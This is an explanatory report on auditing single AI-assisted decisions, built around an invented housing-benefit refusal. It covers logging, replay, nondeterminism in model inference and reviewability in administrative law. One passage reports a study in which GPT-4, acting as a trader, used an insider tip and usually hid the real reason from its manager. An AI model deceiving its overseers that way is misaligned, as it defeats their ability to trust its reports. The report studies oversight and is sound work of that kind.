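# Reconstructing and challenging individual AI-assisted decisions: what an auditor needs to know

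## What it means to audit one AI-assisted decision

An AI-assisted decision is a decision about a particular case that was made either by an AI system or by a person relying on an AI system's output. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) lists welfare, housing, credit, immigration and employment as fields in which organisations already make such decisions. Auditing one means establishing how a single past outcome came about and settling any dispute over it. The reviewer who does this may be an internal investigator, an auditor, a regulator, an ombudsman, a tribunal or a court.

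Two standards describe what a review can achieve. Reconstructability is how fully the reviewer can establish, from the surviving evidence, what shaped a particular output and how people used it. Challengeability is the degree to which someone can raise a specific objection to the decision and a reviewer can investigate and settle it, with a remedy if the objection succeeds.

The following case is invented, and so are its rules. A woman who rents a flat claims housing benefit from her council. She has savings of £11,500, of which £2,500 is compensation for an injury. The council refuses anyone whose savings exceed £10,000. Until 31 March its rules counted compensation as savings; since 1 April they have left it out, which brings her countable savings down to £9,000 and entitles her to the benefit. On 12 May a benefits officer opens her claim and asks the assistant in the council's case software,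 a language model that an outside company supplies, to summarise the file. The summary cites the old rule. The officer refuses the claim that afternoon and copies the assistant's paragraph about savings into the letter. On 9 June the claimant objects that the rule in the letter no longer applied. By then the supplier has moved the assistant to a newer version of the model, and nobody can say offhand whether the officer read the file or only the summary. (The council is the deployer here, the organisation that uses the system to make decisions, and the supplier is the provider.)

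The letter shows that something went wrong, but not why. The model may have learned the old rule in training. A search of the council's manual may have returned an out-of-date page, or someone may have written the old rule into the assistant's instructions and forgotten about it. The officer may have pasted the paragraph from an earlier letter. Each of these causes would put a different party at fault and require a different fix.

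### What shapes an output

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next fragment of a word (a token) is to follow. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Training fixes the numbers inside the model, and they stay the same from one claim to the next until the provider releases a new version. The material the model receives changes between claims. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide for developers from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, lists standing instructions, tools, examples, outside data and message history among the things a model may receive.

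Configuration means everything set around a model that can affect its output: the model version, instructions, retrieved documents, tools, memory, sampling settings, and filters and thresholds. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) similarly distinguish two ways of adapting a model to a task. An organisation can change the model's internal weights by further training, or leave the model fixed and configure it through prompts, retrieval, tools and guardrails.

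When the benefits officer presses a single button marked "summarise", the software assembles a prompt. It starts with the system prompt, the standing instructions that the council or the provider wrote once and that precede every request. The instructions here are to use plain English, cite the rule that applies, and not recommend an outcome. Next comes a prompt template, a form of words with gaps that the software fills with this claimant's details. In the retrieval step, the software searches the council's guidance manual and copies the passages that score highest for relevance into the prompt. The reviewer does not know it yet, but the error entered at this step, because nobody had removed the March edition of the manual from the store, and a superseded paragraph about compensation can match a query about compensation as well as its replacement does.

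The model may also call tools, which are functions that other software runs on request, such as a lookup of the claimant's payment history. The results are added to the prompt. Some assistants keep a memory, meaning notes that the software saves in one session and loads into a later one. When a long file brings the text near the limit of what the model can take in, the software may have the model summarise everything so far and continue from the summary, which developers call compaction. Anthropic warns that aggressive compaction can lose details whose importance appears only later. For example, the summary could leave out a line in a bank letter saying that £2,500 was compensation.

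Sampling settings control how the software picks each token. At a low temperature it mostly picks the likeliest candidates, at a high one it picks less likely candidates more often, and a setting called top-p excludes the least likely ones. Developers can also set a seed, a starting number for the random choices, but reusing a seed only makes the same result more likely, according to OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a list of items that software can log about AI requests. Two requests with identical wording can therefore produce different summaries. Filters may then block or trim the draft, and thresholds determine, for example, how relevant a passage must be before the software uses it.

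The officer then takes over, and his step is part of the decision although it is outside the configuration. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) point out that a human decision-maker complicates any challenge, since a person can misuse a sound output or use discretion to compensate for a bad one. They set this difficulty aside and analyse fully automated decisions, but an auditor of the benefit case has to account for the officer.

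Ordinary logging may not capture the part that mattered on 12 May. A log is an automatic, time-stamped list of events in a system. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises such lists, and its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* ranks what software should record about each request to a model. The provider's name is required. Temperature and most other sampling settings are "Recommended". The standing instructions, input and output messages, and tool definitions are "Opt-In", with a warning that messages are likely to contain sensitive personal information. A council that logged all the required and recommended items but nothing else would have a record of the temperature setting but none of the words the model received.

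The wording of a prompt matters in a dispute. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, a 2025 paper on AI in legal work, treats the prompt behind a legal analysis as "discoverable evidence" and compares the choice of a model with an expert witness's choice of instrument. But an auditor needs more than the text. Ojewale and colleagues invented a scenario in which a bank's mortgage assistant steers a customer towards an unsuitable product. The investigators in it want the model version, templates and settings then in use, as well as the approvals behind the deployment and the authority for any emergency fix. In a companion scenario about clinical notes, the investigators ask how often clinicians accepted the assistant's draft with hardly any edits. According to Ojewale and colleagues, in many organisations this material is scattered across configuration files, tracking tools and email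 threads.

### A record without a route, and a route without a record

A decision record contains the inputs to one decision, the system's configuration at the time, its output, the steps people took and the grounds for the decision. A council can keep an excellent record without giving the claimant any way to object, and it can also hear every objection without keeping a record.

| | The claimant can object | The claimant cannot object |
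|---|---|---|
| **Full record** | The reviewer finds the March paragraph among the retrieved passages, and the council reverses the refusal. | The log contains the March paragraph, but nobody with power over the decision has to look at it. |
| **No record** | A tribunal hears the claim afresh and may award the benefit. Where the old rule came from stays unknown. | The refusal stands and its cause is lost. |

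Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, asks what a decision record must preserve. The paper calls a sufficient record a precondition for contesting a decision, but says the record creates neither a right to contest it nor a procedure for doing so. One of the paper's tests supports this. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms submit a statement of reasons to a public database when they restrict content or accounts. Brandes checked the format of those statements against ten questions. The format has room for full answers to four, partial answers to two, and no answers to the other four, which include how to challenge the decision. The Act requires platforms to tell the affected user about redress, so the gap is in the database record and not necessarily in the notice the user gets. Of 25 real statements, only two touched on any of the four missing questions in their free text.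 That count is rough because a language model did the coding and Brandes checked it without an independent second coder, but the format's lack of a field for how to challenge a decision does not depend on the count.

Brandes also argues that nobody can contest a rule, an input or an authority that no one recorded. This seems right for objections to how the council reached its decision, but too strong for objections to the result. A tribunal that hears the claim afresh needs the claimant's bank statements and the current rules, and it can award the benefit without learning that an assistant was involved. But it will not discover the March edition in the document store, so the next claimant with an injury payment may well get the same letter.

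Brandes separates the merits of a decision from the fidelity of its record, meaning whether the record describes the decision truthfully. If the council's record correctly states that the officer applied the March rule, the record is sound even though the refusal is wrong, and the reviewer can use it to find the error.

### Neighbouring terms

Neither standard has a settled definition. Much of the work that uses the word "reconstructability" dates from 2026 and concerns AI agents, which are systems that act through software tools over many steps. *DNative-Twin* (2026) applies the word to recovering the path from what an agent observed to the action it committed. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) sets a more modest goal, that an auditor with only part of the evidence should still be able to rule out anything beyond a known bound. In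 *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026), reconstructability is a score between 0 and 1 for each of eight properties of a decision.

Solozobov (2026), in *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions*, checked whether sample traces from six vendors' toolkits could fill seven such properties. Completeness ranged from 42.9% to 85.7%, and most toolkits left a gap in the record of the agent's reasoning. The study used one worked example per toolkit and a single annotator, so the figures illustrate the method but are no basis for ranking vendors.

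Two other usages are closer to the benefit case. AEPROSER's *Response to Consultation*, a Spanish outsourcing association's comment on draft guidance about AI in finance, calls for "reconstructibility", an institution's ability to recover the chain linking data, models, decisions, oversight and the people accountable for them. *What an Evidentiary Control Mechanism Looks Like in Practice* includes how the organisation later relied on the output. That reliance belongs in the definition because the officer's use of the summary is half of what happened on 12 May.

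Explainability concerns whether people can understand a system's logic, which they might do without knowing which passages it retrieved for one claimant. Traceability, as Ojewale and colleagues describe it, links a system's behaviour to design choices, data and responsible parties. Reconstructability concerns one output and how it was then used. Reproducibility is the capacity to get the same result again, but a reviewer can identify the paragraph that introduced an error without reproducing it.

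The literature usually uses "contestability" for something close to challengeability, but definitions vary a good deal in scope. Huang and Grote, who think the concept needs more groundwork, define it narrowly as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. They contrast this with a broader account by Alfrink and colleagues, in which contestability secures human intervention through a continuing procedural relationship. Huang and Grote require only that the information be good enough to trigger a review, not that it be good enough to overturn the decision. The claimant's letter is enough by itself to trigger a review, because it cites a rule that ended on 31 March. To overturn the refusal, she must also show that £2,500 of her savings was compensation.

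Challengeability covers the investigation and the remedy as well as the information. This makes it closer to *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), which calls for prompt and impartial reconsideration by reviewers with guaranteed access to the record, and for a visible path from their decision to a remedy. It differs from recourse, in which the person takes the decision to be correct, according to *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026). Advising a claimant to bring her savings below £10,000 and apply again would be recourse, and would not help her if she already qualifies.

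Auditing one decision differs from auditing a whole system. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes audits as independent, evidence-based evaluations against standards fixed in advance, and auditability as a system's capacity to undergo them throughout its life. Its example is the news organisation ProPublica's study of COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, which found racial bias across the system. Such an audit cannot settle one person's case because, as Huang and Grote note, a model can perform equally well for every demographic group and still discriminate against an individual, and it can harm a group without harming each member. An assistant that cites the right rule in 99 summaries out of 100 might comfortably pass a system audit even if the claimant's summary is the one that cites the wrong rule.

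The two exercises do inform each other. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) presents a tool that reports aggregate disparities in a period's hiring decisions and attaches a ranked list of individual decisions for a person to examine. In the other direction, a reviewer who finds that one refusal relied on the March edition has reason to question every refusal since 1 April that depended on compensation.

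### Who is asking

How much evidence an audit needs depends on who it is for. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. He chose the word "consequences" over "sanctions" to include ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but often secure redress. Transparency alone, such as a full log with no route of appeal, does not meet the definition because it need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum.

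Bovens distinguishes at least five kinds of forum (political, legal, administrative, professional and social) and observes that they want different information and judge by different criteria. He calls this the problem of many eyes. In the benefit case, a tribunal will ask which rule governed the claim on 12 May. An auditor will want to know how many other claims met the same paragraph, and the officer's professional peers will want to know whether he read the file. Councillors may care most about who approved the purchase, and a tenants' charity may care most about whether people with injury payments keep losing out. Cobbe and colleagues make the same point about automated decisions, arguing that an adequate account depends heavily on the forum for the kind, level and format of information it needs. *What goes into an explanation?*, from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), similarly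 notes that the details that make a decision clear to one affected person may not make it clear to another.

Forums also face the reverse difficulty, the problem of many hands, because the officer, the staff who maintain the manual, whoever wrote the standing instructions and the provider all contributed to the refusal. Bovens says courts often deal with this by holding the organisation to account as a single body and leaving it to sort out blame internally. A tribunal that does so needs much less detail about the configuration than an internal investigator, who has to find out which of the contributors to correct.

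There are four competing views of what auditing a single decision requires. The first is that the council must be able to rerun the decision with the recorded input and configuration and see whether the old rule reappears. The second, which its proponents call reviewability and derive from administrative law, is that the records must fit the kind of review the decision is likely to meet. The third is that the claimant needs reasons she can dispute, however full the logs may be. The fourth is that a person with the necessary authority should decide her claim afresh rather than investigate the old output.

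## The view that a decision must be able to be run again

According to the first view, the council's account of its decision is untested until somebody runs the 12 May prompt through the same assistant again and compares the results.

The idea is older than today's language models. *A Berkeley View of Systems Challenges for AI* (Stoica, Song and colleagues, 2017), a research agenda, named the ability to "record and faithfully replay" the computations behind a decision as one part of explaining it. In its example, a video security system raises a false alarm, and an engineer runs the same footage through the system again with parts of the picture masked to find which part set off the alarm.

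Banks also want decisions that can be run again because they have long had to validate the models they use. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on AI agents that trade, points out that validation rests on the assumption that a validated version will keep doing the same thing with the same inputs until somebody makes a controlled change. Agents built on language models break that assumption. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) takes the strictest position. It requires that the answer for an insurer's reserves or a bank's capital be the same tomorrow, and that an independent party be able to reconstruct it from the same inputs. It rejects language models as unsuitable for such work, however thorough the logging.

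Aggarwal (2026), in *The Irrecoverable Institution*, proposes "Decision Replay" as the basic standard for banks that use AI agents. He argues that tools for explaining a model's output cannot establish whether the process behind it was authorised. He attributes 35% to 60% of the losses in four failures to an inability to track, audit and act on decisions. Three of the four are Knight Capital's trading losses in 2012, the British gilt crisis of 2022 and the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. None of these three involved a language model, so the figure is weak evidence about AI agents. Regulators have not adopted the standard. According to Ren and colleagues, the American guidance on model risk that took effect in April 2026 does not cover generative or agentic AI.

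### What a re-run adds to a record

Running a decision again lets a reviewer test an explanation they would otherwise have to take on trust. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4, acting as a trader, received an insider tip, traded on it in most runs and usually hid the real reason from its manager. A reviewer who read the agent's report in those cases would get a false reason, but could run the agent again without the tip to see whether it still made the trade.

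Re-running a decision can also show whether a different result comes from a changed model or a changed input. Suppose the council tries the claim again in June and the assistant now cites the right rule. The supplier's new version may have fixed the fault, or somebody may have cleared out the manual. Running the May prompt on the June model, and the June prompt on the May model, would show which change corrected the citation.

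The third attraction is that a reviewer can ask what would have happened otherwise. A record can show that the March paragraph was in the prompt, but not that the summary would have been right without it. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) makes the point in its title: to blame a failure on something earlier in an agent's history, somebody has to run the alternative. (Changing one item at a time to find its influence is a method with difficulties of its own.)

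### Three operations called replay

Writers on the subject use "replay" for at least three different operations, which support different conclusions.

| | What the reviewer does | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Playback** | Reads back the recorded steps and outputs without running the model | Which passages, settings and approvals the record contains | Whether the record is complete and true, and what would have happened otherwise |
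| **Matching re-run** | Runs the model on the recorded input and configuration and compares the results | That the recorded configuration can produce the recorded output | How often it does so, and whether the output was right |
| **Repeated re-runs** | Does the same many times and counts the outcomes | Roughly how likely the outcome was | Which of the possible outcomes occurred on the day |

Aggarwal's Decision Replay means tracing a decision back to the policies and authorisation behind it, which is closer to playback than to a rerun. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) uses "replay" to mean running the decision again under stated conditions and comparing the result with the record. A bank with good logs could meet the first standard and still fail the second completely.

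How much a match proves depends on what the reviewer compares. If a re-run reproduces a 200-word summary word for word, the recorded prompt and model are very probably the ones that were used, because a different configuration would be unlikely to produce the same text by chance. If it reproduces only the word "refuse", many wrong configurations would have done so too. A mismatch means that the record is wrong or that something has changed if the system is known to repeat itself exactly, but on any other system it may only reflect normal variation between runs.

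### Why a second run may differ

The most obvious reason a rerun can give a different result is sampling, the partly random choice of each token. Setting the temperature to zero makes the software choose the most likely token every time, but this setting is not always available. Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) found in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* that the service behind GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accepts a custom temperature only when the user turns off the models' reasoning.

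Even a temperature of zero does not guarantee that a rerun will give the same output, because the order in which a computer adds numbers can change the total. Computers store each number to a fixed count of digits and round after every step. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right first gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100. The same thing happens with the next two numbers, so the total is 100. If it adds the first pair and the last pair separately, it gets 100 and 0.8, and their sum, 100.8, rounds to 101.

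Real chips switch between these two orders depending on how much work they have. Servers group requests that arrive at about the same time into batches. As Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *CoRun*, a graphics chip with a single request may split each sum between its processing units to keep them busy, whereas with four requests it can give each unit whole sums. In the toy example, the claimant's sum would come to 101 if her request ran alone and 100 if it ran alongside three others. Her summary could therefore depend, very slightly, on how many other people were using the service at the same time.

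A difference that small usually doesn't change the output. It matters when two tokens are almost equally likely, because the rounding then decides between them and the rest of the answer depends on that choice. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, gives the best-known demonstration. The researchers gave the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". The researchers showed that the main cause is the varying load on the server, which changes the batch. The calculations behind a model's answer repeat exactly when the batch is the same, although many engineers had blamed the variation on chips whose parallel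 parts finish in an unpredictable order.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or type of graphics chips also changes a model's responses. The effect is largest in reasoning models, where an early rounding difference can change the course of a long chain of reasoning. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), which measured variation in models that grade other models, suggests that responses from hosted services also vary because providers spread requests across different generations of hardware, and because some models send each token to specialised sub-networks in a way that depends on the other requests being processed at the same time. The study could measure the variation only from outside the services, so its results don't show how much each cause contributed.

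A provider can also replace a model without changing its name. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined the public documentation of nine model providers and seven companies that host models. One name, deepseek-chat, covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. All nine providers offer dated or versioned names, and five document a name that customers can fix to one snapshot of the model. None gives outsiders a way to verify that the model answering is the one the provider evaluated. One person did the scoring, although a co-author then audited the evidence for it.

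Undisclosed changes are harder to count. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that hourly checks of 189 hosted models over more than four months found 37 suspected changes, affecting 29 models. The researchers inferred the changes from shifts in the probabilities the services returned. Two providers they asked would not give details, though one said it makes changes regularly. Thirty-four of the 37 suspected changes affected models with public weights, which a customer might have expected to be more stable. Deployers can check for such changes themselves. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a cheap test that needs only the model's output and uses prompts whose answers shift sharply when the model changes even slightly. Running it every week would give a later reviewer at least an approximate date for a change.

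Providers eventually withdraw old model versions. Abraham and Bucknall note that a fixed seed or a zero temperature reduces variation within one snapshot but does not keep that snapshot available. The withdrawal date can depend on the host. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. A reviewer working in June could have re-run a decision through Amazon but not through Anthropic.

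The last group of causes lies outside the model. Suppose that after the complaint the council deletes the March manual on 10 June and re-runs the claim the next day. The search now finds only the current rule and the summary is correct, so the reviewer may conclude that the original error was a temporary fault. The payment-history tool may also return different figures in June. Khatchadourian therefore distinguishes a live re-run, in which the agent calls its tools again, from a controlled one, in which the reviewer supplies the responses recorded at the time.

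Even recorded responses may not fit a rerun, because the agent may send a different query the second time. Khatchadourian's later study, *DFAH-Bench* (2026), includes an agent that handled the same data fault three times. In one run, its search of past repairs matched nothing. In the other two, slightly different wording returned an entry covering 50 earlier cases. All three runs ended in a decision to escalate. A reviewer who had kept only the empty response would have had no recorded response to supply for the other wording.

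### How often decisions repeat

Measured repeat rates vary widely, partly because researchers compare different things. In *DFAH-Bench*, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 each worked three times through 50 invented compliance alerts and 50 invented data faults. About 95% of Terra's decisions and 94% of Sonnet's matched the most common decision for the case. When Khatchadourian compared the whole sequence of tool calls, including each call's inputs and results, agreement was only about 52% for Terra and 45% for Sonnet. Some of those differences were trivial, such as a reworded note to a supervisor, but others changed the evidence the agent received.

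A model can repeat a decision without reproducing exactly the same output. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested several decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of options instead of writing text. One of them, Jev, was run twice on 50 items and made the same decision both times on every item, but its output was identical to the last digit on only 36% of them. That level of difference would not matter in most disputes.

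Cases near a cut-off are the least stable. Ul Haq and colleagues scored 572 CVs seven times with nothing changed between runs. The verdict on whether a candidate fitted the job differed from that candidate's usual verdict 1.7% of the time with GPT-6.1 Sol and 5.6% with GPT-6 Luna. Shortlists of five varied much more. In an average run, 18% of the candidates Sol usually shortlisted lost their places, as did 30% of Luna's, partly because coarse scores produced many ties. An applicant who makes the list in five runs out of seven can complain that chance decided the outcome, which no reading of the log would reveal. This is probably the best practical argument for re-running a decision several times.

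*From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports the closest measurement to the benefit case. A model extracted legal issues from court judgments twice, both times at temperature zero with a fixed seed, and a tax-law expert compared the lists. On a scale where 100% means identical lists, the two runs scored 78% for the issues and, where the issues matched, 73% for the legal references attached to them. The second figure somewhat overstates the inconsistency, because it includes invented citations that differed between runs and that a later filter removes. Even so, which rule a summary cites looks like the kind of detail that can change between runs.

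Open-ended analysis is no more consistent from run to run. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents received the same financial data three times and had to give a yes-or-no conclusion each time. For three leading models, all three runs agreed in 70% to 85% of cases, depending on the model and the data. For Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, all three agreed in 45% of cases on one set of data and 15% on another.

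Whether a decision can be run again also depends on who runs the model. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* reports that when identical requests with the same seed were sent to a model hosted by another company, none of four comparable pairs matched. On a system the researchers controlled, all 34 calls matched exactly. Four pairs is a very small sample, and the host may have ignored the seed. Agents pose a further difficulty, because a different result at one step can change the input to later steps, and the reviewer is then comparing two different cases. This happened in 52 of the 56 calls the researchers made while re-running episodes.

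### What engineers can now fix, and the price

A known remedy for the rounding problem is to make the chip add in the same order whatever the size of the batch. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 answers about Feynman came out identical, but the software ran more slowly. A test load of 1,000 short requests took 26 seconds on ordinary software, 55 on the first repeatable version and 42 on an improved one.

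Later studies report very different slowdowns from making answers repeatable. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when one request in a batch of eleven needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower method and throughput fell by 56%. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74%. Their system keeps the fast method and pads every batch to the same size while the model writes its answer, so that the order of addition never changes. One generation step took 19.4 milliseconds on ordinary software, 88.4 with the fixed-order method and 32.6 with padding. *EigenAI* (2026) reports a slowdown of only about 1.8%, on fixed hardware and software. The tests used different models, chips and workloads, so they cannot establish how large the slowdown would be for a council's supplier.

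A setting labelled "deterministic" does not always produce identical results. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the repeatable modes of vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for running models, by comparing the raw scores for each possible next token. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four setups produced identical scores in every comparison, but with Gemma 3 4B, all four failed in every category of test. A small difference in these scores need not change a word of the answer. The paper's own program, also called Vosti, comes with a machine-checked proof and passed all 5,488 comparisons. It runs faster than vLLM's repeatable mode but slower than SGLang's repeatable mode and both programs' ordinary modes.

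These guarantees hold only for a fixed setup. Zhao and colleagues state that theirs no longer holds if the chips, the low-level software, the number format or the way of dividing the model between chips changes. A council that wants an exact match two years later needs somebody to preserve this whole setup along with the model.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a check that tolerates rounding differences. The reviewer feeds the recorded prompt and answer into the model together and checks, token by token, what the model would have picked next with the same seed. Because the model follows the recorded answer instead of writing a new one, an early difference does not affect the tokens after it. With an honest provider, over 98% of tokens match, and where they differ there are usually only two or three candidates. The method could reliably detect within 300 tokens that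 a provider had substituted a heavily compressed copy of the model. It still requires the seed and a trusted copy of the model, which customers of a closed commercial service do not have.

The other causes mostly call for better record-keeping rather than new techniques. Recording the seed deals with sampling, if the service honours it. Saving the retrieved passages and tool responses deals with a changed manual, at least until the agent makes a new query. Providers can also deal with silent updates, since Abraham and Bucknall found that one host, Replicate, labels every deployed model with a code computed from its contents and keeps old versions available. It is a separate question who can supply an old version when the provider will not.

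### How many matches are enough

Suppose the supplier still has the May version, and the council re-runs the recorded prompt 20 times. Even if the old rule appears every time, 20 runs still cannot show that the configuration always produces the error.

Call the true rate of mismatches *p*. The chance of 20 matches in a row is (1 − *p*)^20. The largest *p* that the result leaves standing at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

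(1 − *p*)^20 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

A system that departs from the recorded result about 14% of the time would still match it in 20 out of 20 runs one time in twenty. To lower the limit on the mismatch rate to 5%, the council needs 59 matches in a row, and to lower it to 1% it needs 299. Five runs, the minimum that *Pinned and Still Unstable* recommends for published rankings of models, are compatible with a mismatch rate of up to 45% even if all five match. By the same formula, the 34 exact matches on the self-run system are compatible with a mismatch rate of up to 8%.

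The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that conditions resemble those when the decision was made. Twenty requests sent one after another on a quiet Sunday may all run in batches of one and so produce the same output, which is little evidence of how the system behaves on a busy Tuesday afternoon.

A failure to reproduce an output is just as easy to misread. If the configuration produces the old rule 5% of the time, there is a 36% chance that 20 re-runs will never produce it (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36). A council that ran the prompt 20 times without seeing the March rule would have very weak grounds for accusing the claimant or the officer of inventing it.

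Differences in the number of runs also distort comparisons between systems. In Khatchadourian's example, a system gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Three runs all agree in 73% of cases, and eight runs in only 43%. A supplier that advertises perfect agreement over three runs has therefore passed an easier test than one that reports it over eight.

### What a match leaves open

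A matching re-run is evidence that the record is accurate, but it doesn't show whether the decision was right. If the March paragraph is in the prompt, the assistant may well cite the March rule on every run, and the refusal will be wrong each time. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) also found repeated wrong answers to questions about contracts. In one set of results, 24 of 30 questions got the same answer on every repetition, and three of those answers were wrong. In another set, 25 of 30 did, and four were wrong.

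Records of repeated runs can also agree when they are all defective in the same way. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian took the records of 48 runs that agreed perfectly and deleted the first tool call from each one, then every tool call. The agreement score stayed perfect because the damaged records still matched each other. Checking whether required tools appeared caught half of the damaged records. Comparing them with a second log, written by other software as each call finished, caught all of them. Logging software that always drops the retrieved passages would also pass a consistency test.

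Ren and colleagues use an invented trade to show what replay can and cannot reveal in a review. On Day 1 a trading agent receives an altered headline, "NVDA upgraded", and stores the belief that the outlook for the chipmaker Nvidia is good. It then orders 2,000 shares on Day 3 and 1,000 on Day 5. A loss on Day 9 prompts a review. Re-running the Day 5 decision on identical inputs mostly gives the same order, so the agent looks sound by that test. The reviewer finds the fault by tracing the records back from the order to the stored belief and then to the headline, and checking the headline against the original news feed, which never carried it. Tracing forward from the belief shows that it affected both share purchases but not a bond trade on Day 4. A comparison with the broker's statement reveals a separate error, since the agent's stored belief is that it holds 3,000 shares and the broker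 has 2,800.

In that story, the reviewer relies mostly on playback and outside evidence. A re-run without the headline would show whether the agent would have bought the shares anyway, but the reviewer has to find the headline first. Ren and colleagues also warn that without a record of the model version and configuration, an auditor who gets a different answer on replay cannot tell whether sampling, a new model or a changed input is responsible. Separating those causes is a large part of replay's appeal, but it depends on the record that replay was supposed to test. By their provisional coding, none of the studies they reviewed records more than three of the five things they consider necessary to reconstruct a decision: time-stamped inputs, the agent's reasoning, the link from order to intent, the model version and configuration, and any human intervention.

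No engineering can make the officer's part in the benefit decision repeatable. He has since heard about the complaint, so if the council shows him the same summary again, he will read it more carefully than he did on 12 May. Even an exact re-run of the assistant would not show whether he looked at the bank letter that afternoon.

Even so, it is reasonable to expect the council to keep the full prompt, the retrieved passages, the settings and the model version, since both a re-run and playback need them. Requiring a successful re-run for an audit to be valid is much harder to defend, because the refusal would become unauditable on the day the supplier withdrew the May model, even though anyone could still read the March paragraph in the saved prompt.

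## The view that records should fit the likely review

Even a council that never reruns a decision must choose which records of it to keep. Reviewability is the view that this choice should depend on who is likely to review the decision and what they will look for. Cobbe and colleagues, who proposed it, want organisations to design automated decision processes so that each stage produces the technical and organisational records a later assessment will need.

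The view comes from English administrative law, under which judges supervise public bodies. A judge reviewing a council's refusal of a benefit generally asks only whether the council reached the decision properly, not whether it was right. The courts have worked out what "properly" means over decades. The official appointed to decide may take advice but may not hand the whole decision to someone else. The official must consider everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, must not rely on incorrect facts, and must not be biased or appear to be.

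Under these principles, a judge could review the events of 12 May without understanding the language model. The judge would ask whether the officer decided the claim himself or in effect let the assistant decide it by copying its paragraph, and whether he took account of the bank letter that identified £2,500 as compensation. The evidence is the assistant's input, its output and what the officer did with that output. Cobbe and colleagues argue that courts could review most automated decisions by public bodies in this way, largely without an explanation of how the model works. They do not propose to hold private companies to public-law standards, but they think any sector would benefit from treating a decision as a process that starts long before the outcome and continues after it.

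Automation may even make this kind of review easier. In his speech *Information Law and Automated Governance*, the UK Supreme Court judge Lord Sales (2023) listed four benefits of automated government, including that programmers can make a system leave a good audit trail.

In administrative law, it also matters when a public body came up with its reasons. In the United States, a court judges an agency's action on the grounds that the agency relied on at the time. Brandes traces this rule from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943) to *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents* (2020), in which the Supreme Court said that an agency may later elaborate on its original reason but may not supply a new one. The Court reasoned that people who sue would otherwise be chasing a moving target. Under such a rule, the council could explain more fully in June why it had counted the compensation, but it could not start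 arguing that the claimant had left a bank account off her form.

According to Cobbe and colleagues, English law imposes no general duty to give reasons, and judges mostly use the reasons a body does give as a clue to how it decided. But Brandes cites an earlier warning by Cobbe that public bodies may offer justifications after the fact, and that an official may need some way to show that he did not simply adopt a system's output. The benefits officer's best protection would have been a note made on 12 May, because a reader cannot tell whether a note written after the complaint is a real recollection or an excuse.

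### Four stages and four tests

Cobbe and colleagues divide the process into four stages. Commissioning covers the definition of the problem, the impact assessment and the purchase. At this stage, somebody at the council decided that the assistant would summarise files and not recommend outcomes. Model building covers collecting and preparing data, training and testing. The supplier did most of this work. Decision-making covers deployment, everyday use and the consequences of each decision, including the letter to the claimant. Investigation covers audits and the disclosure of records to outsiders, which should leave records of their own. Keeping the document store up to date is maintenance, so the March manual falls under deployment, and a review of the model alone would miss it.

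At each stage, the organisation works out who may have to account to whom, then chooses records that are relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible. Information is relevant if it bears on the account a particular forum is likely to want, and accurate if it is correct, complete and representative. It is proportionate if its level of detail matches the transparency the review requires, and comprehensible if its recipients can understand it. For an internal investigator, the retrieved March paragraph meets all four criteria. A file of the probabilities the model gave to each possible token might be accurate, but a benefits tribunal could not use it.

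The records must also show what people did, since daily practice tends to drift from written procedure. A council policy that officers must read the whole file is not evidence that the officer in a particular case read it.

Cobbe and colleagues reject saving everything, partly because of the storage it would take and partly because reviewers could not find what they need. They also worry about privacy, since the records would hold a great deal about vulnerable people, and police or surveillance agencies might want them. Even a huge record can be incomplete. They use the term "unwitting opacity" for cases where the people running a system never think to record some organisational fact because they don't realise it will matter.

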